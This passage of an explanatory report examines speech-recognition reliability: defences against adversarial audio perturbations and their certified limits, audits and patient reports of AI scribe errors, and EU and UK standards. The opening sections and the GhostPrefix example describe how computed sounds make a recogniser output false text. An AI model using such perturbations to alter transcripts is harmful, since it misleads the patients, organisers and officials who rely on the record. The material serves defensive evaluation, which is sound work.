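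Voting alone was clearly not enough. Training the model on noisy speech lowered the WER to 16%, or 12% with ROVER, compared with 9.7% for the undefended model on clean speech. At σ = 0.01, the trained and voting model reached 9%, so the defence cost no accuracy at all. Developers who cannot retrain a model can put a noise-reduction filter in front of it, which works less well. On the first 100 recordings of the collection, the results under the adaptive targeted attack were:

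| Defence | WER without attack | SNR of successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| σ = 0.01, trained on noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| σ = 0.02, trained on noise | 14% | 8 dB |
| σ = 0.01, filter | 17% | 10 dB |
| σ = 0.02, filter | 31% | 5 dB |

The attack still succeeded, but with σ = 0.02 and training it needed about nine times the amplitude. Olivier and Raj consider perturbations above 20 to 25 dB hard to hear, so this put the attack well within the audible range. Untargeted attacks also had to be louder. They made the undefended model completely useless at 25 dB, but the defended ones only at 10 to 15 dB.

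### What the proof guarantees

These are still measurements of particular attacks. The proof starts from how well the recogniser copes with noise. Suppose that, when the program adds noise to a recording, the transcript stays within a chosen WER k of a sentence s with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Olivier and Raj prove that the probability remains above one half after any perturbation with ‖δ‖ < R, where

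R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a threshold must be for a normally distributed value to fall below it with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1.28 for p = 0.9.

The formula comes from the worst case. Adding δ shifts all the noisy copies in one direction. This does the most harm if the recogniser succeeds when the noise along that direction is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) and fails when it is above. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the probability of success is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which falls to one half exactly when ‖δ‖ = R. Any other recogniser with the same p does at least as well.

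The radius is very small for sound. Take one second of speech at 16,000 samples a second, with an RMS of 0.05, σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9:

R = 0.01 × 1.28 ≈ 0.0128

‖x‖ = 0.05 × √16,000 ≈ 6.32

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(6.32 / 0.0128) ≈ 54 dB

The proof covers only perturbations at least 54 dB below the speech. Spread evenly, a perturbation at that limit changes each sample by about 0.0001, or roughly three of the smallest steps in a 16-bit recording. Published attacks are 27 to 35 dB below the speech, which makes their amplitude 9 to 22 times the limit. Even this guarantee requires the recogniser to work in random noise only about 14 dB below the speech (an amplitude of 0.01 against 0.05).

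The 40 dB gap between the two figures has the same cause as the computed sound's advantage over random noise in the simple linear recogniser. Making σ larger does not close this gap. A guarantee at 35 dB with p = 0.9 would require the recogniser to succeed nine times out of ten in noise about 5 dB stronger than the speech. A guarantee at 27 dB would require the same success rate in noise 13 dB stronger than the speech. Whisper large got about a third of the words wrong even when white noise was only as strong as the speech. Longer recordings make the problem worse, because R stays the same while ‖x‖ grows. For ten seconds of speech, the guarantee would start at 64 dB.

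The program also has to estimate p by running the recogniser many times. Even if 1,000 noisy runs all succeeded, they would establish with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993. In the example, this improves the guarantee from 54 to 48 dB. Olivier and Raj write that a useful certificate takes thousands of runs for each recording, which remains impractical for large models. Their own experiments used 16 runs, so they tested the defence but did not certify any transcripts.

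The certificate's guarantee is also fairly weak. It covers a single noisy transcript rather than the result of the vote, and it limits the WER rather than the change in meaning. If k is 25%, transcribing "do not delete the file" as "do delete the file" satisfies the condition, because only one word in five is wrong.

The proof does not cover perturbations larger than R. A fake phone notification before someone speaks is far larger, and so is the difference between a recording and a version rebuilt by a vocoder. The proof also does not apply to commands sent by laser, because the recogniser transcribes them correctly.

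## Errors and incidents observed in everyday use

Laboratory tests can show how a recogniser fails, but audits, surveys and case reports are needed to find out whether its mistakes ever reach a patient or a suspect. These sources show that the software makes serious errors in everyday use and that the people who are supposed to check its output sometimes miss them. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a collection of complaints leaves out the consultations that went well and the errors that nobody noticed.

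Reports of everyday errors rarely reveal the cause. Most of the evidence concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. A scribe typically transcribes the conversation and then has a language model summarise it. If the note names the wrong drug, the cause could be a noisy room, the patient's accent, the recogniser or the summary. Finding out which requires the recording and the transcript, but often only the note remains.

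### The Ontario audit

In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised the way the Canadian province had approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. The auditor did not test the products herself. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had given every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations had checked the resulting notes. The audit counted the problems they found:

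| Problem in the notes | Products (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missing mental health details in both tests | 6 |

Every product had at least one of these problems. Some notes included blood tests or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned. Others stated that the doctor had found no masses, or that the patient was anxious, although neither had come up in the recordings.

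These are numbers of products, not error rates for notes. If 17 products missed mental health details in at least one test and six of them did so in both, 23 of the 40 notes had this problem. The wrong drug appeared in between 12 and 24 notes. Since every product received the same recordings, one hard-to-recognise drug name could explain all the drug errors. Two simulated consultations are far too few to represent the range of patients a doctor sees.

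The vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. According to the audit, the vendors could still have run each recording several times or changed the notes. Either would have made the products look better than they were, so this weakness in the test is unlikely to have exaggerated the errors.

*AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports two objections from doctors. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, points out that the tests date from 2024 and that models have improved a lot since then, which is a good reason not to judge current products by the results. Physicians also complained that the audit ignored their duty to review every note. The audit does mention guidelines that tell doctors to do this, but adds that the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

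The scoring system helps explain how products with such errors won approval. Accuracy made up 4% of the maximum score, compared with 30% for the vendor's presence in Ontario. A vendor could score zero for accuracy, security and control of bias and still pass. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give these criteria more weight.

News coverage of the audit focused mainly on the invented information. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), written by doctors who use scribes, argues that the most important finding was the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims. For instance, 11 of the 20 vendors had submitted no independent security audit or certificate.

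Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, defended the programme, insisting that the AI scribes' fabrications had occurred in testing and not during medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a law firm's post on Mondaq, reports that officials also said nobody had reported harm to a patient, although about 5,000 physicians in the province were using scribes.

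This is some reassurance about frequent, obvious injuries, but little about less visible harm. Harm is reported only if someone notices the error, traces it to the scribe and tells the authorities. A missing detail about depression might delay treatment by months without anyone connecting the delay to the note.

### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began researching AI scribes after people told its local branches that scribes used in their appointments were putting errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), combines a representative poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from people who chose to respond to a separate survey.

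One patient, who worked in healthcare, noticed a wrong diagnosis in their summary and eventually had it corrected after being told it was a "typo". Another patient, who has a communication disability, found that the notes did not match what they had meant to say. Laboratory tests make it plausible that the recogniser had trouble with this patient's voice, but the patient's account does not establish that. A third patient thought a letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

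At the end of August, *The Guardian* reported further details of the Healthwatch cases, which The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* summarises. One patient was wrongly informed that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result had been "null demyelination", meaning there was none. Dropping "null" reversed the meaning, as dropping "not" would in "do not delete the file".

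Other scribes replaced a drug with one that has a similar name, left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed Prozac, so that instruction was invented and does not fit The Next Web's description of the errors as real sentences that came out slightly wrong.

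The wrong drug name may well have been a mishearing, since similar names sound alike. The missing "null" could have come from either stage. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes the original as a summary of an MRI scan, so it isn't certain that anyone read the phrase aloud.

The responses of 44 volunteers cannot show how common such errors are, because people who had a bad experience have more reason to respond. But patients may also miss many errors. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of any scribe. Many of their doctors probably did not use one, but patients who do not know about a scribe have less reason to check the note for its mistakes.

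Doctors who use AI scribes report errors too. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Among these users, 32% saw errors often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant or critical implications. Yet 55% rated the scribe's notes better than their usual ones. These doctors had chosen to use the software, so their opinions may be more favourable than a check of the notes would be.

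The Australian medical insurer Avant published errors that doctors had reported. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* mentions notes recording a neurological examination that never took place and an oral contraceptive prescribed for a man.

### Mishearing or bad summary?

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment, found both of these errors again and offers some evidence about their causes. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. They wrote 40 of the consultations themselves and took the rest from two existing British and American collections. No real patients took part, so the experiment tested products that are in use but did not observe them in everyday practice.

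A language model searched every note for errors and proposed 5,898 that seemed important. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings but only about 265 separate errors, because the search often found the same error more than once. These errors affected 177 notes, or 31.3%.

One product, Scribe A, received a written transcript of each consultation instead of audio, yet 21.3% of its notes had verified errors. Mishearing cannot explain these, so the language model that writes the notes must itself be a major source of error. In 53 findings, all from Scribe A, the note left out a diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient.

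The other two products processed the recordings, and 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes contained errors. The extra 20 points can't be attributed to speech recognition alone, because the products also write notes differently. Fox and colleagues also warn against ranking them. Measuring the recogniser's share would require running the same product on the audio and then on a correct transcript, and comparing the notes.

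Individual errors give some clues to their source. In one apparent recognition error, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Either the recogniser or the language model could have added the allergy. A doctor who relied on the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

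Some notes of telephone consultations recorded physical examinations that had not taken place. In one call, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note described the patient's rash as if the doctor had seen it. A better recogniser would not prevent this, because the patient had talked about a rash and the mistake was to present that description as the doctor's observation.

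Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that he had seen transcription errors but no summarising errors. His scribe once wrote that a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and once that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink at all. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient can easily spot a wrong country, but missing information is harder to notice, so doctors may underestimate how often it is omitted.

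Some doctors now repeat important details, spell out the names of medicines, or give both the brand and generic names. This gives the recogniser another chance to identify words that cannot be predicted from context, but the language model can still leave them out.

### Why the published rates disagree

The figure of one note in three depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues tested this by reviewing a fifth of the notes again. The model confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Between 28% and 97% of these notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

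Two clinicians checked samples of the 618 findings. One agreed with 20 out of 21 and the other with 12 out of 12, but they also considered all 13 of the rejected errors in their samples to be real. The strict standard may have excluded many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible mistake, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other studies that Fox and colleagues cite used different methods, and their results vary accordingly:

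| Who judged the notes | What they counted | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, on 356 of their own AI-drafted notes | accidental omissions | 18% |
| A vendor's study, AI-drafted notes | hallucinations | 31% |
| The same study, notes by physicians | hallucinations | 20% |
| Another vendor's automated reviewer | errors | 24.4% |
| Clinicians without help, in that vendor's study | errors | 6.2% |

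The unit matters as well. In another study, 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. This sounds much better than one note in three, but suppose a note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently. The share of notes with at least one hallucination is then

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of notes that contain errors. The two figures may still describe products of similar quality.

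The most relevant comparison for deciding whether to use a scribe is with doctors' own notes, and it is unresolved. The vendor's study found more hallucinations in AI-drafted notes than in physicians' notes, but it reported them in a fifth of the physicians' notes, so its method may have counted harmless inferences. Healthwatch England also considers it unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians. A study summarised in BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) found high accuracy overall but large differences between products, so the answer may depend on the product.

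### A film in a police report

In December 2025, an AI-written draft of a police report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the officer's body camera had recorded the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing at the scene. The department had just begun testing two programs that write reports from body camera recordings. Vice's *An AI Generated Police Report Claimed a Cop Transformed Into a Frog* names Draft One as the program responsible.

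The recogniser may have worked correctly here. If it transcribed the film's dialogue accurately, a test that counts every spoken word would give it a perfect score. The failure came when the software treated the dialogue as part of the incident. Tests with background voices usually measure how much those voices disturb the transcription of the main speaker, not whether a later program can identify who was present.

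An officer will notice if a draft report says a colleague turned into a frog, but a crime drama on the same television might have added a threat or a mention of a gun, which could look normal in a police report. An officer who remembers the scene imperfectly might leave it in, and it could then affect a prosecution. The case shows that background speech can enter a draft as fact, but it doesn't show that this has ever misled a court.

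### Recordings that nobody meant to make

A recogniser can also do harm by activating at the wrong time. In a voice assistant, a small program on the device continuously compares incoming sound with a wake word such as "Hey Siri". If the match exceeds a threshold, the device starts recording and may send the audio to the company. As with a bank's voice check, a lower threshold produces more false matches.

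Even a very accurate wake-word detector will sometimes start a recording by mistake because it listens continuously. Suppose it makes one decision a second and wrongly detects the wake word once in a million decisions. At 86,400 decisions a day, it would make an unwanted recording about every 12 days. Ten million homes with one device each would produce 864,000 unwanted recordings a day.

Word error rate (WER) does not count accidental activations, since the resulting transcript may be accurate. The harm comes from recording a conversation that the speakers believed was private. A television can also activate a device, which may then carry out a command it recognises in the programme. Checking for the owner's voice would prevent some of these activations, but not those caused by the owner's own conversation.

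Users have sued Apple and Google over recordings by Siri and Google Assistant, and both companies settled. A settlement is weak evidence about the technology because it usually ends the case before a court decides how often the devices recorded by mistake or what happened to the audio.

Transcription software can expose private speech even when it starts as configured and transcribes every word correctly. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a breach of patients' privacy at a hospital in September 2024. A former employee's transcription tool, which the hospital had not approved, recorded a meeting where staff discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

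Patients have similar concerns about scribes. In the Healthwatch England poll, 48% were comfortable with one at a routine check-up, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. In two of the published stories, people felt violated when they discovered afterwards that a surgery had used one. A patient who suspects a device is recording may also leave out something the doctor needs to know, and no measure of transcription accuracy would detect that.

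### Real attacks and voice fraud

Criminals have used cloned voices to trick people into sending money. Such fraud is weak evidence about attacks on speech recognisers, because the voice usually has to convince a person rather than a machine. The criminal can use ordinary cloning software, does not need to perturb the audio, and can try someone else if the first call fails.

An attack on a transcript is harder and often less profitable. The attacker may need access to the recogniser's internals and a loudspeaker close to the microphone, and must still find a way to benefit from the false text. Someone who wants a colleague to miss a meeting could send a fake email instead of playing a sound computed to fool the recogniser.

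Victims are also more likely to discover a voice fraud than a successful perturbation. After a fraud, money is missing and the victim remembers a call. A perturbation leaves only a wrong transcript, which looks like any other error. In the GhostPrefix demonstration, a hidden sound added a sentence to the notes saying that a meeting was cancelled. An organiser who found this sentence would probably blame the software, and if the service had already deleted the audio, nobody could prove there had been an attack.

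Even a complete absence of confirmed attacks would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened. Suppose that victims recognise and report 1% of attacks. The probability that n attacks produce no report is

0.99ⁿ

If victims recognised one attack in 100, 100 attacks would have a 37% chance of leaving no report, and 300 attacks would have about a 5% chance. At that rate, a lack of reports would be good evidence against thousands of attacks but could not rule out dozens. If victims recognised only one attack in 1,000, even 3,000 attacks would have a 5% chance of leaving no report.

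The argument does not make such attacks likely, because it applies equally to many crimes that nobody commits, and attackers face practical obstacles. An absence of reports would be more informative about attacks with visible consequences, such as a smart lock that opens or a payment that the owner did not make, because people investigate those. To detect unnoticed changes to meeting notes or uploaded recordings, investigators would need to keep the original audio and run it through a second recogniser. A large disagreement between the two transcripts could also result from ordinary noise, but it would identify recordings worth examining.

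## What reliability standards ask and what they would change for users

In Ontario, a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still get its AI scribe approved. Newer rules in Europe and Britain set higher expectations for developers and buyers, but none includes a test that a speech recogniser has to pass.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its strictest technical rules for "high-risk" systems. The most relevant rule, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and the metric used. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings, which for a speech recogniser would include noise, echo and bad phone lines. They must also withstand attempts by outsiders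 to change their output. Developers must address attacks, including adversarial examples, "where appropriate".

The article does not specify what level is appropriate. A developer could apparently meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting a single WER on clean speech, which would give a buyer no warning of failures with a distant microphone or over the phone. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

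Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites this delay as one reason for the changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the rule now applies from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

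### Which speech products count as high-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intends. The listed sensitive uses include classifying emergency calls, evaluating the reliability of evidence, helping to examine asylum applications and assisting courts. Transcription is not listed, so the same recogniser can be part of a high-risk system in an emergency control room and fall outside Article 15 when it captions a lecture.

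Developers can also claim an exemption from the high-risk class. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists four grounds, including narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work for an assessment. If an asylum office uses a recogniser to transcribe interviews and an official decides from the transcript, the developer might argue that transcription is a narrow procedural task. But if a second program uses the transcript to assess the applicant's story, the draft guidelines treat the two programs as one system, and the recogniser loses its exemption. A misheard date could harm the applicant in both cases. Requiring a person to check the output is not enough to exempt a system.

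Most everyday voice products will probably stay outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The amended Act narrows the definition of "safety component", and its introduction excludes systems that only assist users or offer convenience. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* predicts the same for most smart-home appliances, as long as a failure would cause discomfort or higher bills rather than danger. A voice assistant that unlocks the front door is a harder case, because its purpose is convenience but a false command could let in a burglar. The Act's high-risk list also leaves out biometric systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a bank's voice login.

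The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) classify only some regulated products as high-risk. AI scribes could be among them as medical devices, so their status in the EU depends first on medical device law.

### Britain's rules for note-taking tools

In July 2026, Britain's medical regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), settled whether many scribes count as medical devices. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains the decision with nine examples. A scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, or if it drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions the speakers explicitly mentioned. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval.

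Two of the examples describe the same software, which is not a medical device when the vendor sells it as a way to summarise conversations but is one when the vendor claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that the regulator could treat similar products more or less strictly depending on how they are marketed, and that responsibility would fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry association techUK welcomes the clarity.

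The physicians' objection fits the evidence better. A summary that turns "null demyelination" into "demyelination" contains a false diagnosis, whatever the vendor intended. The MHRA names hallucination as a known hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce risks through design before they rely on warnings. But its guidance leaves the safe use of products that are not medical devices to others. The Next Web reports that none of the 27 scribes in use in England's health service is classed as a medical device.

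Most of the work therefore falls to the organisations that buy scribes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises them to define measures of accuracy, collect monitoring data independently of the supplier, and confirm that the product works for people with different accents. It also warns about speech disorders and badly placed microphones. The guidance reflects the evidence on speech more closely than any of the other official documents, but it does not prescribe recordings, a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so a hospital could follow it by running either a careful study or a few informal trials.

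The guidance is also inconsistent with the MHRA's decision. A box in its appendix still says that generative AI summarisation is likely to make a product a medical device, although NHS England revised that part to match the regulator's position. A buyer who reads only the box could wrongly conclude that a simple scribe is likely to be a medical device.

NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists suppliers that have submitted evidence about their own products. NHS England checks whether the submissions are complete and leaves the assessment to local organisations, so a listed product may not have been independently tested. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, recommends contracts that let hospitals monitor performance when the supplier updates its model. This matters because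 an update can introduce new errors as well as fix old ones.

### General standards for security and robustness

NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a taxonomy that gives AI developers common names for attacks that alter an input, corrupt training data or extract private information. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that NIST separates threats to predictive AI from threats to generative AI. A speech recogniser that uses a language model as its decoder has features of both kinds of AI. The taxonomy is not a test, but it helps testers decide which attacks to consider.

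NIST's digital identity guidelines cover voice logins rather than transcription. They allow a biometric to be used for login only with a physical device the person has registered, such as a phone or security key. A matching voice is therefore not enough by itself, which limits what a thief can do with a cloned voice.

The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, describes ways to assess robustness. The second part covers formal methods, which aim to prove how a network behaves over a range of inputs. For speech, such a proof can be correct but of little use. For example, the guarantees from randomised smoothing only cover changes to the audio that are quieter than those in published attacks.

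The European standards body ETSI has set baseline security requirements for AI in EN 304 223. They cover AI systems in general, from design to disposal. Like the NIST and ISO/IEC documents, the standard contains no test specific to speech, so a developer could follow all of them without testing a recogniser on children's voices.

### What a speech standard could require

A useful standard would first require separate results for each recording condition and speaker group. An average over conditions would mislead buyers, because systems like Qwen2-Audio and Nova 2 fail under different conditions. The groups should include children, people with speech disorders and speakers of the accents common where the product is sold. Results on phone audio matter for a call centre but hardly at all for a dictation program on a laptop.

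Each average error rate should come with the rate that only the worst tenth of utterances exceed, and with a similar figure for speakers. Someone with a severe speech disorder needs to know whether the product works for people with similar speech, and an average over mostly mild cases does not show this.

The standard should count invented text separately from other errors. Testers would need recordings of silence and noise, but also of short, mumbled and cut-off speech, where a speech detector does not help. People should check at least a sample by ear, because simple automatic rules often mistake ordinary errors for inventions.

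Attack tests need to use adaptive attacks against the complete product, including its defences. Tekeste and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy with and without an attack, and how many requests and how much computation the attacker could use. Without these details, a developer whose product stops a weak attack could claim the same protection as one whose product stops a strong attack. Tests of a smart speaker should use its real microphone and include attacks that use ultrasound and light.

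A recogniser should also be able to withhold text when its confidence is low. In the simulated consultation that produced a false aspirin allergy, a gap marked "inaudible" would have prompted the doctor to ask again. But developers could make error rates look better by setting the recogniser to withhold too much, so the standard would have to count withheld text as well. Suppose a recogniser makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 utterances. If it withholds 50 utterances that include 15 of those errors, the serious error rate in the remaining text falls from 2% to about 0.5%. If 40 of those 50 came from a group of speakers who contributed only 100 utterances, that group would lose 40% of its utterances, compared with 5% overall.

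A product should ask for confirmation before it does something that is hard to undo. The confirmation should use a different channel, such as a button on the owner's phone, because an attacker who can play "open the door" can usually also play "yes". Requests for confirmation should be rare enough that people still read them. A doctor who has to approve every sentence will soon do so without reading, so scribe software might instead highlight drug names, doses and negations, and replay the few seconds of audio behind each one.

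These requirements would affect users differently:

| Use | Errors that matter most | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Live captions | whole phrases missing or invented | marked gaps, and published results for different accents |
| Medical notes | wrong drugs, lost negations, invented findings | a separate check of important details before the doctor signs |
| Voice control of locks or payments | commands the owner never gave | a request for confirmation on another device |
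| Police reports | background speech presented as fact | a link from each statement to the recording |

### How many tests are enough?

Some errors are so harmful that a buyer may want proof that they are rare. Suppose a standard requires that critical errors, such as a lost "not" in a command, occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 utterances. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent utterances is

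(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, a recogniser with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 should have at most a 5% chance of getting through without an error:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A recogniser that makes a critical error once in every 50 utterances, on average, would still have a 13% chance of completing a 100-utterance test without one.

The test is also hard on good products. A recogniser with half the permitted rate, 1 in 2,000, would get through 2,995 utterances without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would fail about one time in four. A standard can be fairer by allowing a few errors in a longer test, as long as the testers fix the number beforehand:

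| Critical errors allowed | Utterances needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |

These numbers apply to each condition separately. Six recording conditions and five speaker groups make 30 combinations, which together require 89,850 utterances without an error. At five seconds each, that is about 125 hours of speech. If errors were independent, a recogniser with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 in every combination would pass all 30 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. It would make sense to require this level of proof only for the most dangerous errors and the conditions in which people will use the product. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100 takes only 299 utterances without an error.

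The utterances also have to be independent, and 100 sentences from one person are not. If each speaker contributes m utterances and the errors within a speaker have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent utterances. With 30 speakers, 100 utterances each and a correlation of only 0.05, 3,000 utterances are worth about 500. An error-free test would then support a claim of about 1 in 170 instead of 1 in 1,000. This is a serious problem for rare speech disorders, because testers may not be able to find thousands of speakers, or even hundreds.

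Testers can save money by adding echo, noise or a phone codec to the same recordings instead of making new ones for each condition. A program can then compare the transcripts with the known text, so that people only need to check the differences. Testers still need to record real people, because synthetic voices are too easy to transcribe.

No number of random trials can prove that a recogniser is safe from attack. An attacker searches for a sound that will fool the recogniser, so it can pass 3,000 ordinary trials and still fail on the first computed perturbation. The standard would need to require testers to report the result of the attack search separately from the ordinary error rate, along with how much effort the search took.

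### Keeping or deleting the recording

The recording is often the only way to trace an error in a note, but anyone who gains access to it can hear a patient talk about their mental health or domestic abuse.

Current English guidance favours deleting recordings. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. It suggests that doctors tell patients the recording will be deleted after this check.

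This protects privacy, but it also removes the evidence before the patient has read the note. The patients who reported errors to Healthwatch England found them in records and letters that a clinician should already have checked. Patients have a right to request a copy of the recording, and the organisation must then pause deletion, but this does not help if the recording is already gone when they discover the mistake. Keeping it for a few weeks after the patient receives the note would give them time to object. During that period, access could be limited to cases where the patient or doctor disputes the note.

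Monitoring accuracy takes far fewer recordings than settling disputes. If a health service checks a random 1,000 of 100,000 consultations and finds serious errors in 5%, the true share is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. It could delete the other 99,000 recordings without losing much precision. But a sample this small would not settle most individual disputes and would probably miss a rare attack. A standard should set separate rules for disputes and monitoring, instead of using either purpose to justify keeping every recording.

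Consent makes the sample less representative if people with sensitive problems or unusual voices refuse more often, and the remaining recordings will then make the recogniser look better than it is. Testers should at least report how many people in each group refused. In England, doctors do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell patients at the start, and patients can refuse. NHS England also advises doctors to explain if a refusal might mean less time to interact, which could make it harder for some patients to say no. This guidance does not cover using recordings to develop a product.

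Processing speech on the user's own device avoids sending the audio to a company. The user could keep the recording encrypted until they have checked the transcript, then delete it. But a small device may need a smaller model, and smaller versions of Whisper made many more errors in noise. Smaller hardware does not always mean a poor transcript, since the fine-tuned recognisers for impaired speech that ran on ordinary processors lost little accuracy. An attacker who extracts the model from the device also gets the internals needed for a white-box attack. On-device processing does not keep the finished note private once someone shares it.

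Anonymised recordings would be easier to share for testing, but anonymisation changes the voice, which is often what is being tested. Software that replaces a hoarse or unsteady voice with a clear one may remove the features that cause recognition errors. Such recordings are better suited to testing whether a scribe leaves out a diagnosis than whether it accurately transcribes a person with dysarthria. They also only partly protect the speaker's identity.

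For tests of unusual voices, it is safer to leave the recordings unaltered and control who can use them. An independent laboratory could keep the audio, run developers' software on its own computers, and give developers only the results. The amended AI Act may make this easier in Europe. It extends the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary, and with safeguards.

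### Cost, learned tests and small developers

Developers could reasonably object that testing all 30 combinations for every update would take a lot of money and time. Companies might then update their products less often, even when an update would fix errors. A standard could require the full test for a new model and a shorter one for small changes, with more extensive checks if the shorter test finds a difference. It could also set much lower requirements for captions on private videos than for software for emergency calls. For medical notes, doctors and patients already do some of this work when they find and correct errors.

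Developers will also tune their systems to any fixed test, much as the models fine-tuned on impaired speech learned the prompts. An independent laboratory can keep its recordings secret and replace some each year, leaving enough old ones to compare results over time. It should also limit how many times a developer can take the test. A recogniser with a critical error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts. Secrecy makes the test harder for outsiders to check, so the laboratory should publish its methods and, if the speakers have agreed, release recordings it no longer uses.

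The cost of testing is a greater concern for small developers. A large company can spread it over millions of users, while a small team that adapts a public model for a rare language or speech disorder may have only a few hundred. If the team cannot afford the test, a standard meant to protect these speakers could take away the only product that works for them. The amended AI Act extends some of its relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, but a team with less paperwork still needs recordings to test with.

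Public funding for the recordings and laboratory would help, and small developers could pay reduced fees. They could also reuse published results for the original model, but only as a starting point, because fine-tuning may change the model's errors without removing its weaknesses to attack. If a product serves too few people for a large test, the developer could publish the number of speakers and errors with a confidence interval. Finding no critical errors in 300 independent utterances supports only a claim that the critical error rate is at most about 1 in 100. Someone whom every other recogniser misunderstands may still find that good enough for writing messages, though not for controlling a wheelchair.
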